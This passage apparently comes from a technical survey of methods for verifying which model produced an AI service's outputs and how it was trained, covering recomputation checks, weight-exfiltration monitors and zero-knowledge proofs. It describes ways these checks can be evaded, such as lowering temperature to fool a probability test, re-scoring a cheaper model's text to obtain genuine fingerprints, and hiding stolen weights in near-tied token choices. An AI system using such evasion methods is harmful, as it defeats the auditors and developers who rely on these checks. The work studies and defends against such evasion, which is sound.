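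Such ties are rare. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. As in training, the provider must not be free to choose the seed afterwards, so either the customer supplies it or the provider commits to it in advance.

### How many tokens it takes to detect a substitution

Token-DiFR, the main method in the paper, scores each token by its distance from the winning total, so "pot" scores 0, "mat" 0.79 and "car" 3.50. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with those of honest runs. A single token is weak evidence because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, often more than 95% of the time.

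The researchers tested three open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in most configurations. The honest runs used different GPUs and sometimes split the model across four of them. In each dishonest run, they made one change: storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 (which makes the choice of tokens more random), or using the wrong seed.

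The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and uses only thresholds that would flag at most 1% of honest batches. The last column is for Activation-DiFR, a variant that compares the model's internal activations instead of the chosen tokens.

| Change | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 1,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
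|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit working memory | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A single long answer is enough to detect that a model has been quantized to 4 bits, but detecting subtler cost-cutting takes thousands of tokens. The verifier missed the small temperature change because it had to tolerate noise from several kinds of hardware. When it used the same GPUs and software as the provider, it detected this change too, within a few thousand tokens. A provider that makes subtle changes for only a few customers would be harder to catch, because a single short answer contains too little evidence and averaging over all customers' answers dilutes it.

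Knowing the seed also makes the check harder to evade. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how probable the answer is according to the claimed model. The researchers evaded this test by running the 4-bit model at a lower temperature, so that its answers looked as probable on average as the claimed model's. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

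A provider that uses standard sampling software and accepts seeds does no extra work, and the verifier runs the model once over each answer it samples. Token-DiFR is a laboratory prototype, but in November 2025 the researchers also tried it on five companies' public Llama 3.1 8B services. They switched off random choice, which makes a seed unnecessary, and scored about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that the service differs from the verifier's reference copy, but not why. A dishonest provider could also pass this audit by using the right model only when a customer switches off random choice.

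### Fingerprints from inside the model

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), published before DiFR, compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its predictions. Storing all the activations of even the last layer would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens of an eight-billion-parameter model. The provider instead keeps the 128 largest values once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations in one pass and counts how many of the 128 values differ in rough size (their binary exponent). It rejects the output if more than 38 differ, and it also applies limits to differences in the finer digits.

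In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest runs on different hardware and software gave at most 28 mismatches, while a different model gave at least 125. Even a short hidden instruction in the prompt to always praise tacos caused at least 67. There were no false alarms or misses, but Ong and colleagues concede that 8-bit models are hard to distinguish from 16-bit ones, and that slight fine-tuning or small changes to a prompt may escape detection. Activation-DiFR compresses the activations differently and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

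Both kinds of fingerprint show that the real model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider can have a cheaper model write the answer, then pass the finished text through the real model once and send the genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider gains little this way, since it has to run the real model anyway. But if a single pass is three to five times as efficient as generation, the provider can still save money. A provider with other motives could pass off any text as the real model's, including text by a model that nobody has tested for safety. Token-DiFR closes this gap, because the text also has to match the seed.

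TOPLOC has nevertheless had the most demanding real use, which rates as a pilot with real parties on the maturity scale. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, trained a 32-billion-parameter model using strangers' computers. These computers generated practice answers for reinforcement learning, and trusted machines checked random samples before the answers were used in training. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. To catch text written by a smaller model, the trusted machines also checked for too many tokens to which the real model assigned low probability. Prime Intellect had an easier task than a regulator, since it owned the weights, planned to release them, and could withhold rewards from anyone who failed a check.

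### Verification as a by-product of privacy

A customer who runs a public model on someone else's computers may want to hide the prompt as well as check the answer. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) propose building the check on top of the method that hides the prompt, which adds little overhead. Their fastest version uses secure multi-party computation, which splits the data among several machines so that none of them can read it unless they all collude.

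The customer inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, into the prompt at random positions and prevents them from affecting the other tokens. A trusted party has already computed what the real model predicts after many such triples, and the customer compares the provider's results for the sentinels with these stored results. The provider can't treat the sentinels specially because it can't see which tokens they are. In tests on small models, honest runs differed from the stored results by at most 10.9 on the paper's distance measure. The distance was at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning and at least 3,499 with 8-bit quantization, so a threshold of 15 to 20 separates honest runs from both changes.

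The weakness is that the provider can skip tokens. If it leaves out one token at random from a prompt of 100 plus three sentinels, it has a 97% chance of avoiding the sentinels. The second version of the protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens, and a small program recognizes the pattern in the output about 99% of the time. A provider who skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1% chance of being right. But the customer is supposed to accept only if the pattern is right at every token. If errors at different tokens were independent, an honest provider would fail about 63% of the time on a prompt of 100 tokens. A practical version would have to tolerate some errors, which would also let a provider skip some tokens.

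Three sentinels add about 2% to the computation for a prompt of 128 tokens. The underlying privacy scheme adds far more. With it, generating 100 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model took about 38 minutes, compared with 10 hours for zkLLM, an earlier system that uses zero-knowledge proofs. Pal and colleagues' system is therefore a laboratory prototype, useful mainly to people who would use the privacy scheme anyway. They also assume that the model's weights are public, which rules out most frontier models.

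### Stopping weights from leaking through answers

Recomputation can also protect the developer from theft of the model's weights. An attacker who controls a server that runs the model could leak the weights by encoding them in the model's ordinary answers. Wherever the model assigns two words about the same probability, the server could return one word to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the bits. The developer can't block this channel, because the server has to send text to customers.

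Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defense in three steps.

1. A separate server logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated machine recomputes a secret random sample of the logged answers.
3. The security team investigates any large discrepancies.

An attacker who wants to avoid detection can then use only tokens that the verifier accepts. A position carries no hidden information if the verifier accepts only one token there, and one bit if it accepts two. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, an answer of 1,000 tokens could hide at most 20 bits. If the attacker could choose freely from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, an answer of the same length could hide 17,000 bits.

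On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the defense cut the hidden capacity by more than 99.5%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that it would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. The limit on capacity holds for any hiding scheme, but it depends on an honest verification machine and a log that the attacker can't alter. It also covers only the text channel, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk.

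A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), suggests that setting off the alarm reliably is harder than the first paper implied. In honest traffic on four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match, and between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. The paper then tested a rule that raises the alarm at the first token the original classification labels dangerous. Against an attacker who didn't know the seed, this rule missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every honest stream of 250 answers.

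Their alternative accumulates evidence across answers. The monitor starts with a value of 1, raises it after an answer with suspicious mismatches (those that weren't near-ties), and lowers it after an answer without them. The researchers set the steps so that honest traffic doesn't increase the value on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of honest traffic ever bringing the value to 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors gives a total false-alarm risk of 1%. The guarantee no longer holds if the model, the software or the mix of prompts changes.

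With this rule, the monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can hide the message only in near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. On one model, the monitor caught such an attacker leaking 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it hadn't caught one leaking 0.030 bits per token after 250 answers. The method protects weights much better than small secrets, because at that rate leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400.

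### Signing and recomputing at Anthropic

In an October 19, 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported a prototype of this kind of check. The prototype runs on production inference (the computing that answers real requests) and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic introduced digital signatures on all its internal token traffic. The signatures have already detected one integrity glitch, which was extremely rare and benign.

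The company also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification". It said its aim is high assurance that nobody has tampered with the stream of tokens, which can be achieved in several ways, and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. In the update, the company doesn't say how the prototype checks the weights, how often it would detect a substitution, or what it costs. The system is more advanced than a laboratory prototype because it handles production traffic, but it is not a pilot of outside verification, since Anthropic is both prover and verifier.

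A signature shows who sent the tokens, but as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*, it is only a statement by the party the customer is trying to check. Recomputation shows whether particular weights would have produced the tokens, but not who ran the model, since anyone with a copy of the weights could have. The two work best together, because a provider that signs each answer along with its seed and a hash of the declared weights can't later disown an answer that fails recomputation.

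### Who can run the check

Recomputation requires the weights, the model's full input text, and usually the seed. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have all of these. The provider keeps the weights secret, and often its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning as well. Customers can check an open-weight model themselves, as in the audit of Llama services, but for a closed model they have to rely on the developer or on an auditor with access to the weights.

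An auditor would also need a sample of real traffic, since a dishonest provider might recognize the auditor's own questions. Real traffic contains customers' private conversations. Because the provider usually keeps the log, the auditor also needs some assurance that it is complete, such as signed receipts that customers can check against the log.

The provider's declaration has to cover more than the weights, because a provider can also change a model's behavior with hidden instructions or by altering its calculations as it answers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* suggests that companies pledge not to make such changes without disclosing them, and that third-party verification should probably follow the pledges. Recomputation can support this verification if the provider declares its whole setup, since even a short hidden instruction left a clear trace in TOPLOC's tests. The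 declaration would also have to include shortcuts such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. DiFR sketches a way to check this that requires the provider to record how it chose each token, but does not test it.

With that access, recomputation gives a good statistical answer to question 4 with little compute, at least for substitutions as crude as a different model or 4-bit weights. A developer that won't hand over its weights can instead use a machine that both sides trust (possibly a secure enclave) or a zero-knowledge proof, as with training.

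## Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs

Unlike recomputation, a zero-knowledge proof lets the developer keep its weights private. The developer commits to them once and then sends a proof with each answer, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer. But with FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, the provider needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as for ordinary inference.

### Turning a model into a statement about integers

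Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by matrices of weights and applies a few non-linear functions, such as exponentials. To prove one pass through the stack, the prover has to do five things.

1. Commit to the weights, for example with a Merkle root.
2. Convert the weights and activations into integers in a finite field.
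3. Prove that each matrix product is correct.
4. Prove that each non-linear function is correct, usually by looking up the result in a public table.
5. Prove that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

A finite field here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, with arithmetic that wraps back to 0 after *p* − 1. If *p* is 97, then 60 + 50 is 13. Arithmetic in a field is exact, so it avoids the rounding differences that complicate recomputation. If an equation in the field is false, a random test will expose it with a probability the verifier can calculate.

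The prover first has to convert fractions to whole numbers. With a scale factor of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 94.72, which rounds to 95, and a weight of −0.37 becomes *p* − 95. The prime *p* must be large enough that no sum wraps around by accident. A sum of 4,096 products of signed 8-bit integers is at most 4,096 × 127 × 127, or about 66 million, which fits in a field with a 31-bit prime (about two billion). Each product carries the scale factor twice, so the prover divides by 256, rounds, and proves that it rounded correctly.

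### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with only 3*n*². Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 2), and calculates:

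- B*r* = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- A(B*r*) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- C*r* = (19 + 44, 43 + 102) = (63, 145)

If C were correct, the last two lines would match. They differ, so the verifier rejects the claim without having multiplied A by B.

If the verifier draws the entries of *r* at random from the field, a false product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Each error in C is multiplied by one entry of *r*. Whatever the other entries are, only one of the *p* possible values for that entry lets the row containing the error pass the check. In the example, the false 51 would have passed only if the second entry of *r* had been 0. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing the product.

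The prover must commit to the product before the verifier picks *r*. If it knew *r* would be (1, 2), it could submit a false bottom row of (45, 49), because 45 + 98 is also 143. In a proof without back-and-forth, *r* comes from a hash of the commitment instead.

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read both matrices, and one of them contains the secret weights. The 1990 sumcheck protocol lets the prover do this work too. The verifier first combines the rows and columns of C using random multipliers. This turns a claim about all *n*² entries into one about a single dot product of two vectors of length *n*. The sumcheck then shrinks the two vectors until each is a single number.

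One round is enough for vectors of length two. The bottom-right entry of the true product above is the dot product of (3, 4) and (6, 8), which is 18 + 32 = 50. Draw a straight line through each pair, so that *x* = 0 gives the first number and *x* = 1 the second. The lines are 3 + *x* and 6 + 2*x*, and their product is

*g*(*x*) = (3 + *x*)(6 + 2*x*) = 2*x*² + 12*x* + 18.

The prover sends *g*, and the verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. The verifier then picks a random *x*, say 5. At *x* = 5, the first line has the value 8 and the second 16, and their product, 128, matches *g*(5).

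A prover who claims 51 must send a different polynomial, such as 2*x*² + 13*x* + 18, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. At *x* = 5 this gives 133, which isn't 8 × 16. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes the round with probability at most 2/*p*.

For longer vectors, each round pairs the first half of the entries with the second half and draws a line through each pair. Evaluating each line at the random *x* replaces the pair with one entry, which halves the vector's length. Vectors of 4,096 entries take 12 rounds. The prover sends three numbers per round, and a false claim passes with probability at most 24/*p*, which is negligible for a 255-bit prime. Designers who prefer small primes for speed draw the random numbers from a larger field that contains the small one.

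The verifier ends up needing just two numbers. One is a combination of the weights with known random multipliers, and the prover shows that it agrees with the commitment. The other is a combination of the layer's inputs, which becomes a claim about the layer below. The verifier can therefore work back from the answer to the prompt without seeing the weights. The zero-knowledge versions also mask the intermediate numbers the prover sends, which would otherwise reveal a little about the weights.

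After computing a matrix product, the prover needs only about *n*² more steps to prove it this way. In theory, then, proving the matrix products that dominate ordinary inference takes little extra computation. Much of the remaining overhead comes from committing to intermediate values, proving the non-linear functions, and doing field arithmetic on chips that weren't designed for it.

### Tables for the other functions

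A field has addition and multiplication but no exponentials, so the prover uses a public table of inputs and rounded outputs. A tiny table for the exponential function might contain the pairs (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 7) and (3, 20). The prover must show that every pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

In one common technique, a random number turns each pair into a single value, so that the rows of the table become *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. Suppose the prover used (1, 3) twice and (3, 20) once. It commits to these counts, and the verifier picks a random α and checks that

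1/(α − *t*₁) + 1/(α − *t*₃) + 1/(α − *t*₁) = 2/(α − *t*₁) + 1/(α − *t*₃).

The left side has one term for each pair used, and the right side has one for each row of the table, multiplied by its count. If the prover had included the false pair (1, 4), the left side would contain a term with no counterpart on the right, and the two sides would agree for only a few values of α. The prover can prove the equation with a sumcheck.

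In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) used tables with 65,536 entries for the exponential and three other functions. On three language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, the tables caused no detectable change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Replacing the functions with simple polynomials more than doubled perplexity, although Wang notes that other systems do much better with polynomials by tuning them to the model.

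### Linking layers and tokens

A prover could correctly prove every layer and still cheat by feeding made-up numbers into the middle of the model. To prevent this, NanoZK has the prover commit to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next, and the proofs for both layers have to use the same commitment. This lets separate machines prove the layers in parallel. The chance of error adds up over the layers, but it is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.

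A verifier could save time by checking only some of NanoZK's layer proofs, but Wang warns that tampering confined to the other layers would go unnoticed. Recursion, in which the prover proves that it has checked the earlier proofs, also saves verification work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a DeepSeek model and produces proofs whose size doesn't grow with the model. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead build proofs for reusable operations, which a developer can combine to suit a new architecture.

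A model generates an answer one token at a time, but the prover can certify the finished sequence, as *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) does, instead of modeling the whole generation loop. Recomputation saves work in the same way. If the service picks tokens at random, the statement being proved also has to cover the seed and the rule for picking.

### What rounding to integers changes

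The proof is exact, but it applies to an integer version of the model. The two versions usually behave almost identically, and Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. But when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences can change which one the model picks. A provider that serves the ordinary floating-point model but generates proofs with the integer version would therefore sometimes be unable to prove an answer it had produced honestly. The simplest remedy is to serve the same integer version that is used for the proofs.

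Evaluators would then have to test the integer version as well. FlashProve's published results, for example, are for a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. In the recomputation tests with DiFR, a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights counted as a substitution, so a regulator would have to say which version it had approved.

A proof cannot simply keep floating-point numbers and tolerate small errors, because a finite field has no useful notion of a small error. With *p* = 97, half of 12 is 6, but half of 13 is 55, because 2 × 55 = 110, which wraps around to 13. A single division has turned an error of 1 into an error of 49, so a verifier cannot tell honest rounding from fraud. Bitan and colleagues (2025) try to fix this with a sumcheck for approximate computations, in which a claim only has to be close to the truth. Such a check would need a tolerance, which would have the same weakness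 as in re-runs of training.

*Sable* (2026) avoids the tolerance by proving inference bit for bit. After warm-up, it proved inference for a 4,096-token sequence in 92 seconds. The first proof on a new machine took over 25 minutes, nearly all of it spent compiling code, which is needed only once per machine and type of GPU.

### How far the cost has fallen

The table lists the main systems. It gives the time for one pass through all or part of a model for the systems above DeepProve, and the number of tokens proved per minute or second for DeepProve and those below it. Wang collected the figures for ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT from earlier papers. A dash marks a missing figure.

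| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | 32-thread CPU | 67 minutes | 7.8 KB | – |
| zkLLM (2024) | Model of GPT-2's size | A100 GPU | 15.8 seconds | 126 KB | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 32-thread CPU | 21.8 seconds | 101 KB | – |
| NanoZK (2026), measured | One layer, 128 numbers wide | One CPU | 94 seconds | 5.7 KB | About 1.8 seconds |
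| NanoZK (2026), projected | GPT-2, all 12 layers | 12 GPUs | About 2 minutes | 83 KB | About 30 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | – | 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds |

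Even the three oldest systems are hard to compare directly. According to Gailly and colleagues, zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM focuses on particular components such as softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Wang's paper also reports 15 minutes for zkLLM on the same type of GPU, probably for a larger model. In the comparison by Pal and colleagues, zkLLM took about six minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model.

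NanoZK's headline numbers need the most careful interpretation. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, because at 256 the proof ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB. For GPT-2's layers, which are 768 wide, the paper estimates 68 seconds each by extrapolating from the smaller layers and assuming that a GPU would speed up the main operation 15 to 30 times. It compares this figure with ZKML's 67 minutes, but the 68 seconds cover only one of GPT-2's 12 layers. By the same estimate, proving all 12 in turn would take about 14 minutes. The two-minute figure in the table is for proving them in parallel, with a GPU for each layer.

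DeepProve was an advance because it proved every token of an answer, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. But its models are small. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes what appears to be a repeat of the Gemma test, using a model with only 0.27 billion parameters. The repeat reached 57.1 tokens a minute on 24 CPU threads, about 11% slower than the reported rate for that setting. The paper also notes that DeepProve runs the integer model before its proving timer starts, so comparisons based on that timer omit part of the prover's work.

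Attestable's figures are for a model more than a hundred times larger than that one. The company is an Israeli start-up founded by three mathematicians in 2025 (CTech, *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*). In August 2026 it announced that it had solved a problem considered impossible. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares the announcement with the company's more modest technical post, which describes the benchmarks as alpha results. The post gives speeds of 53 tokens a second for one sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 for a batch of four sequences of 4,000. The prover can't handle more than 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 accepts, and it converts matrix products to integers, though it proves the non-linear functions in floating point.

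These speeds imply that the longest proof took about five minutes. But the post doesn't name the proof system or analyze its soundness, and as of August 12 outsiders could not repeat the test. A fast prover is of little use if false claims can pass verification, so Attestable's figures deserve less weight than those of systems whose code or proofs others can inspect.

FlashProve offers the clearest measure of progress because an earlier system had already proved outputs of the same model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the earlier proof took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second, so it needs about nine seconds for the same number. That is more than 5,000 times faster, though some of the difference may come from the hardware.

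### FlashProve's conditions

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The amount of work FlashProve does depends on the weights in use, and it keeps the rest in about 290 GB of ordinary memory, so one GPU with 80 GB is enough. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. A single GPU would need almost five years to prove that many at full length.

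*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the rate of 110 tokens a second is for batches of 24 requests. A batch takes nearly four minutes. A single request runs at about 17 tokens a second, so a full-length one takes about a minute. Users would therefore get the answer before the proof. Each proof is also thousands of times larger than the text it covers.

The prompt and answer together can't exceed 1,024 tokens. This is a serious limit for auditing frontier models, which often read long documents or work as agents for hours. If a regulator could demand proofs only for short requests, a dishonest provider could safely use another model for the long ones. Attestable and *Sable* handle sequences about 16 times as long, which is still short for an agent.

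The overhead also depends on the baseline, so ratios from different papers can't be compared unless their baselines match. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic compared FlashProve with an efficient server running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight GPUs. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across the runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, when the server was most efficient. *Sable* instead compares its proving time with the time needed to read the input and generate 16 tokens. Reading is much faster per token than writing, so the overhead looks larger than it would if the baseline included long answers.

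Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it, so no provider will prove every answer, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. The auditor would get 1,000 proofs per million answers, enough to catch bulk substitution if the provider signed its answers before the sample was drawn. The provider must also face consequences for failing to deliver a proof, or it will report a technical fault instead.

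### Trusting the proof software

A proof system that is sound on paper can still accept false proofs if the program that checks them has a bug. Anthropic had more reason than usual to worry about this, because Claude helped build FlashProve and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore stated and proved the main security properties in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

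FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, but is slow. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use and gave the same result as the Lean version on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code, so a person still has to compare them.

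The proving program has no such formal guarantee. This matters more to the developer than to the verifier, because a faulty prover could leak information about the weights but can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

### What a valid proof establishes

According to Wang, the verifier learns only that some set of weights matching the commitment turns this input into this output. A provider could commit to a cheap or dangerous model and still give a valid proof for every answer. The evaluator can use the proof to answer question 4, whether the deployed model is the tested one, only if they know that the same commitment covers the model they tested. Establishing that requires a separate proof or a trusted witness at the test.

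The evaluator needs to check the input as well as the weights. NanoZK lets the prover keep the input private and reveal only a commitment to it. A developer could use this to hide its system prompt, but the evaluator would then have to check that the deployed service uses the system prompt that was tested, or at least one the evaluator has approved.

The verifier usually has to know the model's architecture too, such as the number of layers and their sizes, because it is part of the statement being proved. Some developers treat this information as a trade secret. The proof also doesn't hide the customer's prompt from the provider, which has to read it to run the model.

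If those conditions hold, a proof gives stronger assurance than recomputation. The auditor doesn't need the weights, and a proof for one short answer exposes even a subtle quantization that the statistical tests could detect only over thousands of tokens. If the seed is fixed in advance, an exact proof also prevents a thief from hiding stolen weights in the choices between nearly tied tokens, though the thief could still hide them in answers that come without a proof.

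A proof doesn't show that the answer is true or safe. If the tested model has a backdoor, the provider can produce valid proofs for the backdoored answers as easily as for any others.

All the systems in the table are laboratory prototypes, and Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate progress. In a useful pilot, an outside evaluator would record the commitment during a safety test and later demand proofs for answers given to real customers. Current systems are fast enough to do this for short requests to a model that the provider is willing to serve in integer form.

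## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would show how a developer got a model's weights while keeping the weights and training data secret. A proof that an answer came from certain weights doesn't show this. A verifier can check it by repeating parts of the training run, but then sees the weights and some of the data.

The obstacle to proving a whole training run is cost. Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead at about 500,000 times, a figure that Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang quote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). At that rate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The 2026 paper proposes a much cheaper check, which would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs. Most of the saving comes from proving only a small random sample of the run. The scheme is still only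 a design.

### Why training is harder to prove than inference

A model only has to run forward, from input to output, to answer a prompt. Each training step also needs a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which adjusts the weights.

In a layer with a single weight of 3, an input of 2 gives an output of 6. If the correct output is 5 and training minimizes half the squared error, the gradient at the output is 6 − 5 = 1. The backward pass multiplies this by the input to get the gradient for the weight, 1 × 2 = 2, and by the weight to get the gradient for the layer below, 1 × 3 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8. In a real layer, the forward multiplication and the two backward ones are matrix products, so for each matrix product in the forward pass, the prover has to prove two more in the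 backward pass.

The prover must also carry the optimizer's state correctly from each step to the next. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. FlashProve commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment for about 16 million requests, but a prover can't do this for training because the weights change at every step. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training often involves random choices, which the proof must also cover.

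According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a single fine-tuning step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. A frontier training run has a hundred thousand steps or more, spread over thousands of chips.

### Proofs for small models and for fine-tuning

The first systems appeared in 2023. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Its prover doesn't have to follow the order of the training run and can combine the proofs for different layers and steps. It handled image models with tens of millions of parameters. Garg and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), aimed to prove that a committed model came from running a declared learning algorithm on committed data, but did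 so only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), their system takes an hour to make the commitments and ten minutes to prove the training for a model with about 1,000 parameters, and the proof is 350 MB. Kaizen (2024) proved full backward passes for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, taking about 15 minutes per training step.

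VeriLoRA, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, extended zero-knowledge proofs of training to language models by proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation than full training. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each layer. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while an add-on made of two matrices, each 4,096 by 8, has only 65,536. Because the original weights don't change, the prover can commit to them once, which takes between three and nine minutes, and reuse that commitment at every step.

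VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU to prove one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* ran the code and measured 327 seconds to prove a step on the largest model with an input of 2,048 tokens. (The two papers share an author, so this is not a fully independent test.) Checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as producing it. Still, fine-tuning runs can be short. At 250 seconds per step, one GPU could prove a run of 1,000 steps in about three days.

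*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about training data. Its proof fails if the prover uses an example from outside the approved set, skips or reorders an update, changes the training settings, or exceeds a quota on some kind of data. The reported time is 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found no model size for that figure.

These systems are laboratory prototypes. For a fine-tuned add-on, they can answer question 1, whether the declared run produced these weights, and part of question 2, on compute and data rules. They don't show where the original model came from. They also prove an integer version of the training, while GPUs normally run a floating-point one. Balan and colleagues point out that the verifier generally has to be given the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, to check such proofs.

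### A blueprint for a full training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to remove all three limits for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which every weight changes. Their example is a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The scheme has four parts.

1. Before training, the prover publishes a commitment to the data, the starting weights and a detailed specification of one training step. The specification lists the layers, the number formats, the optimizer, the order of the data and even the order in which the chips add numbers. The verifier sees only its hash.
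2. During training, the prover computes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. It also hashes each step's roots together with the previous step's record, so that it can't insert or rewrite a step later.
3. An independent device records the traffic between servers and publishes hashes of it.
4. The verifier challenges the prover on randomly chosen steps, layers and values. The prover repeats the chosen step on its own GPUs and proves that the values are right.

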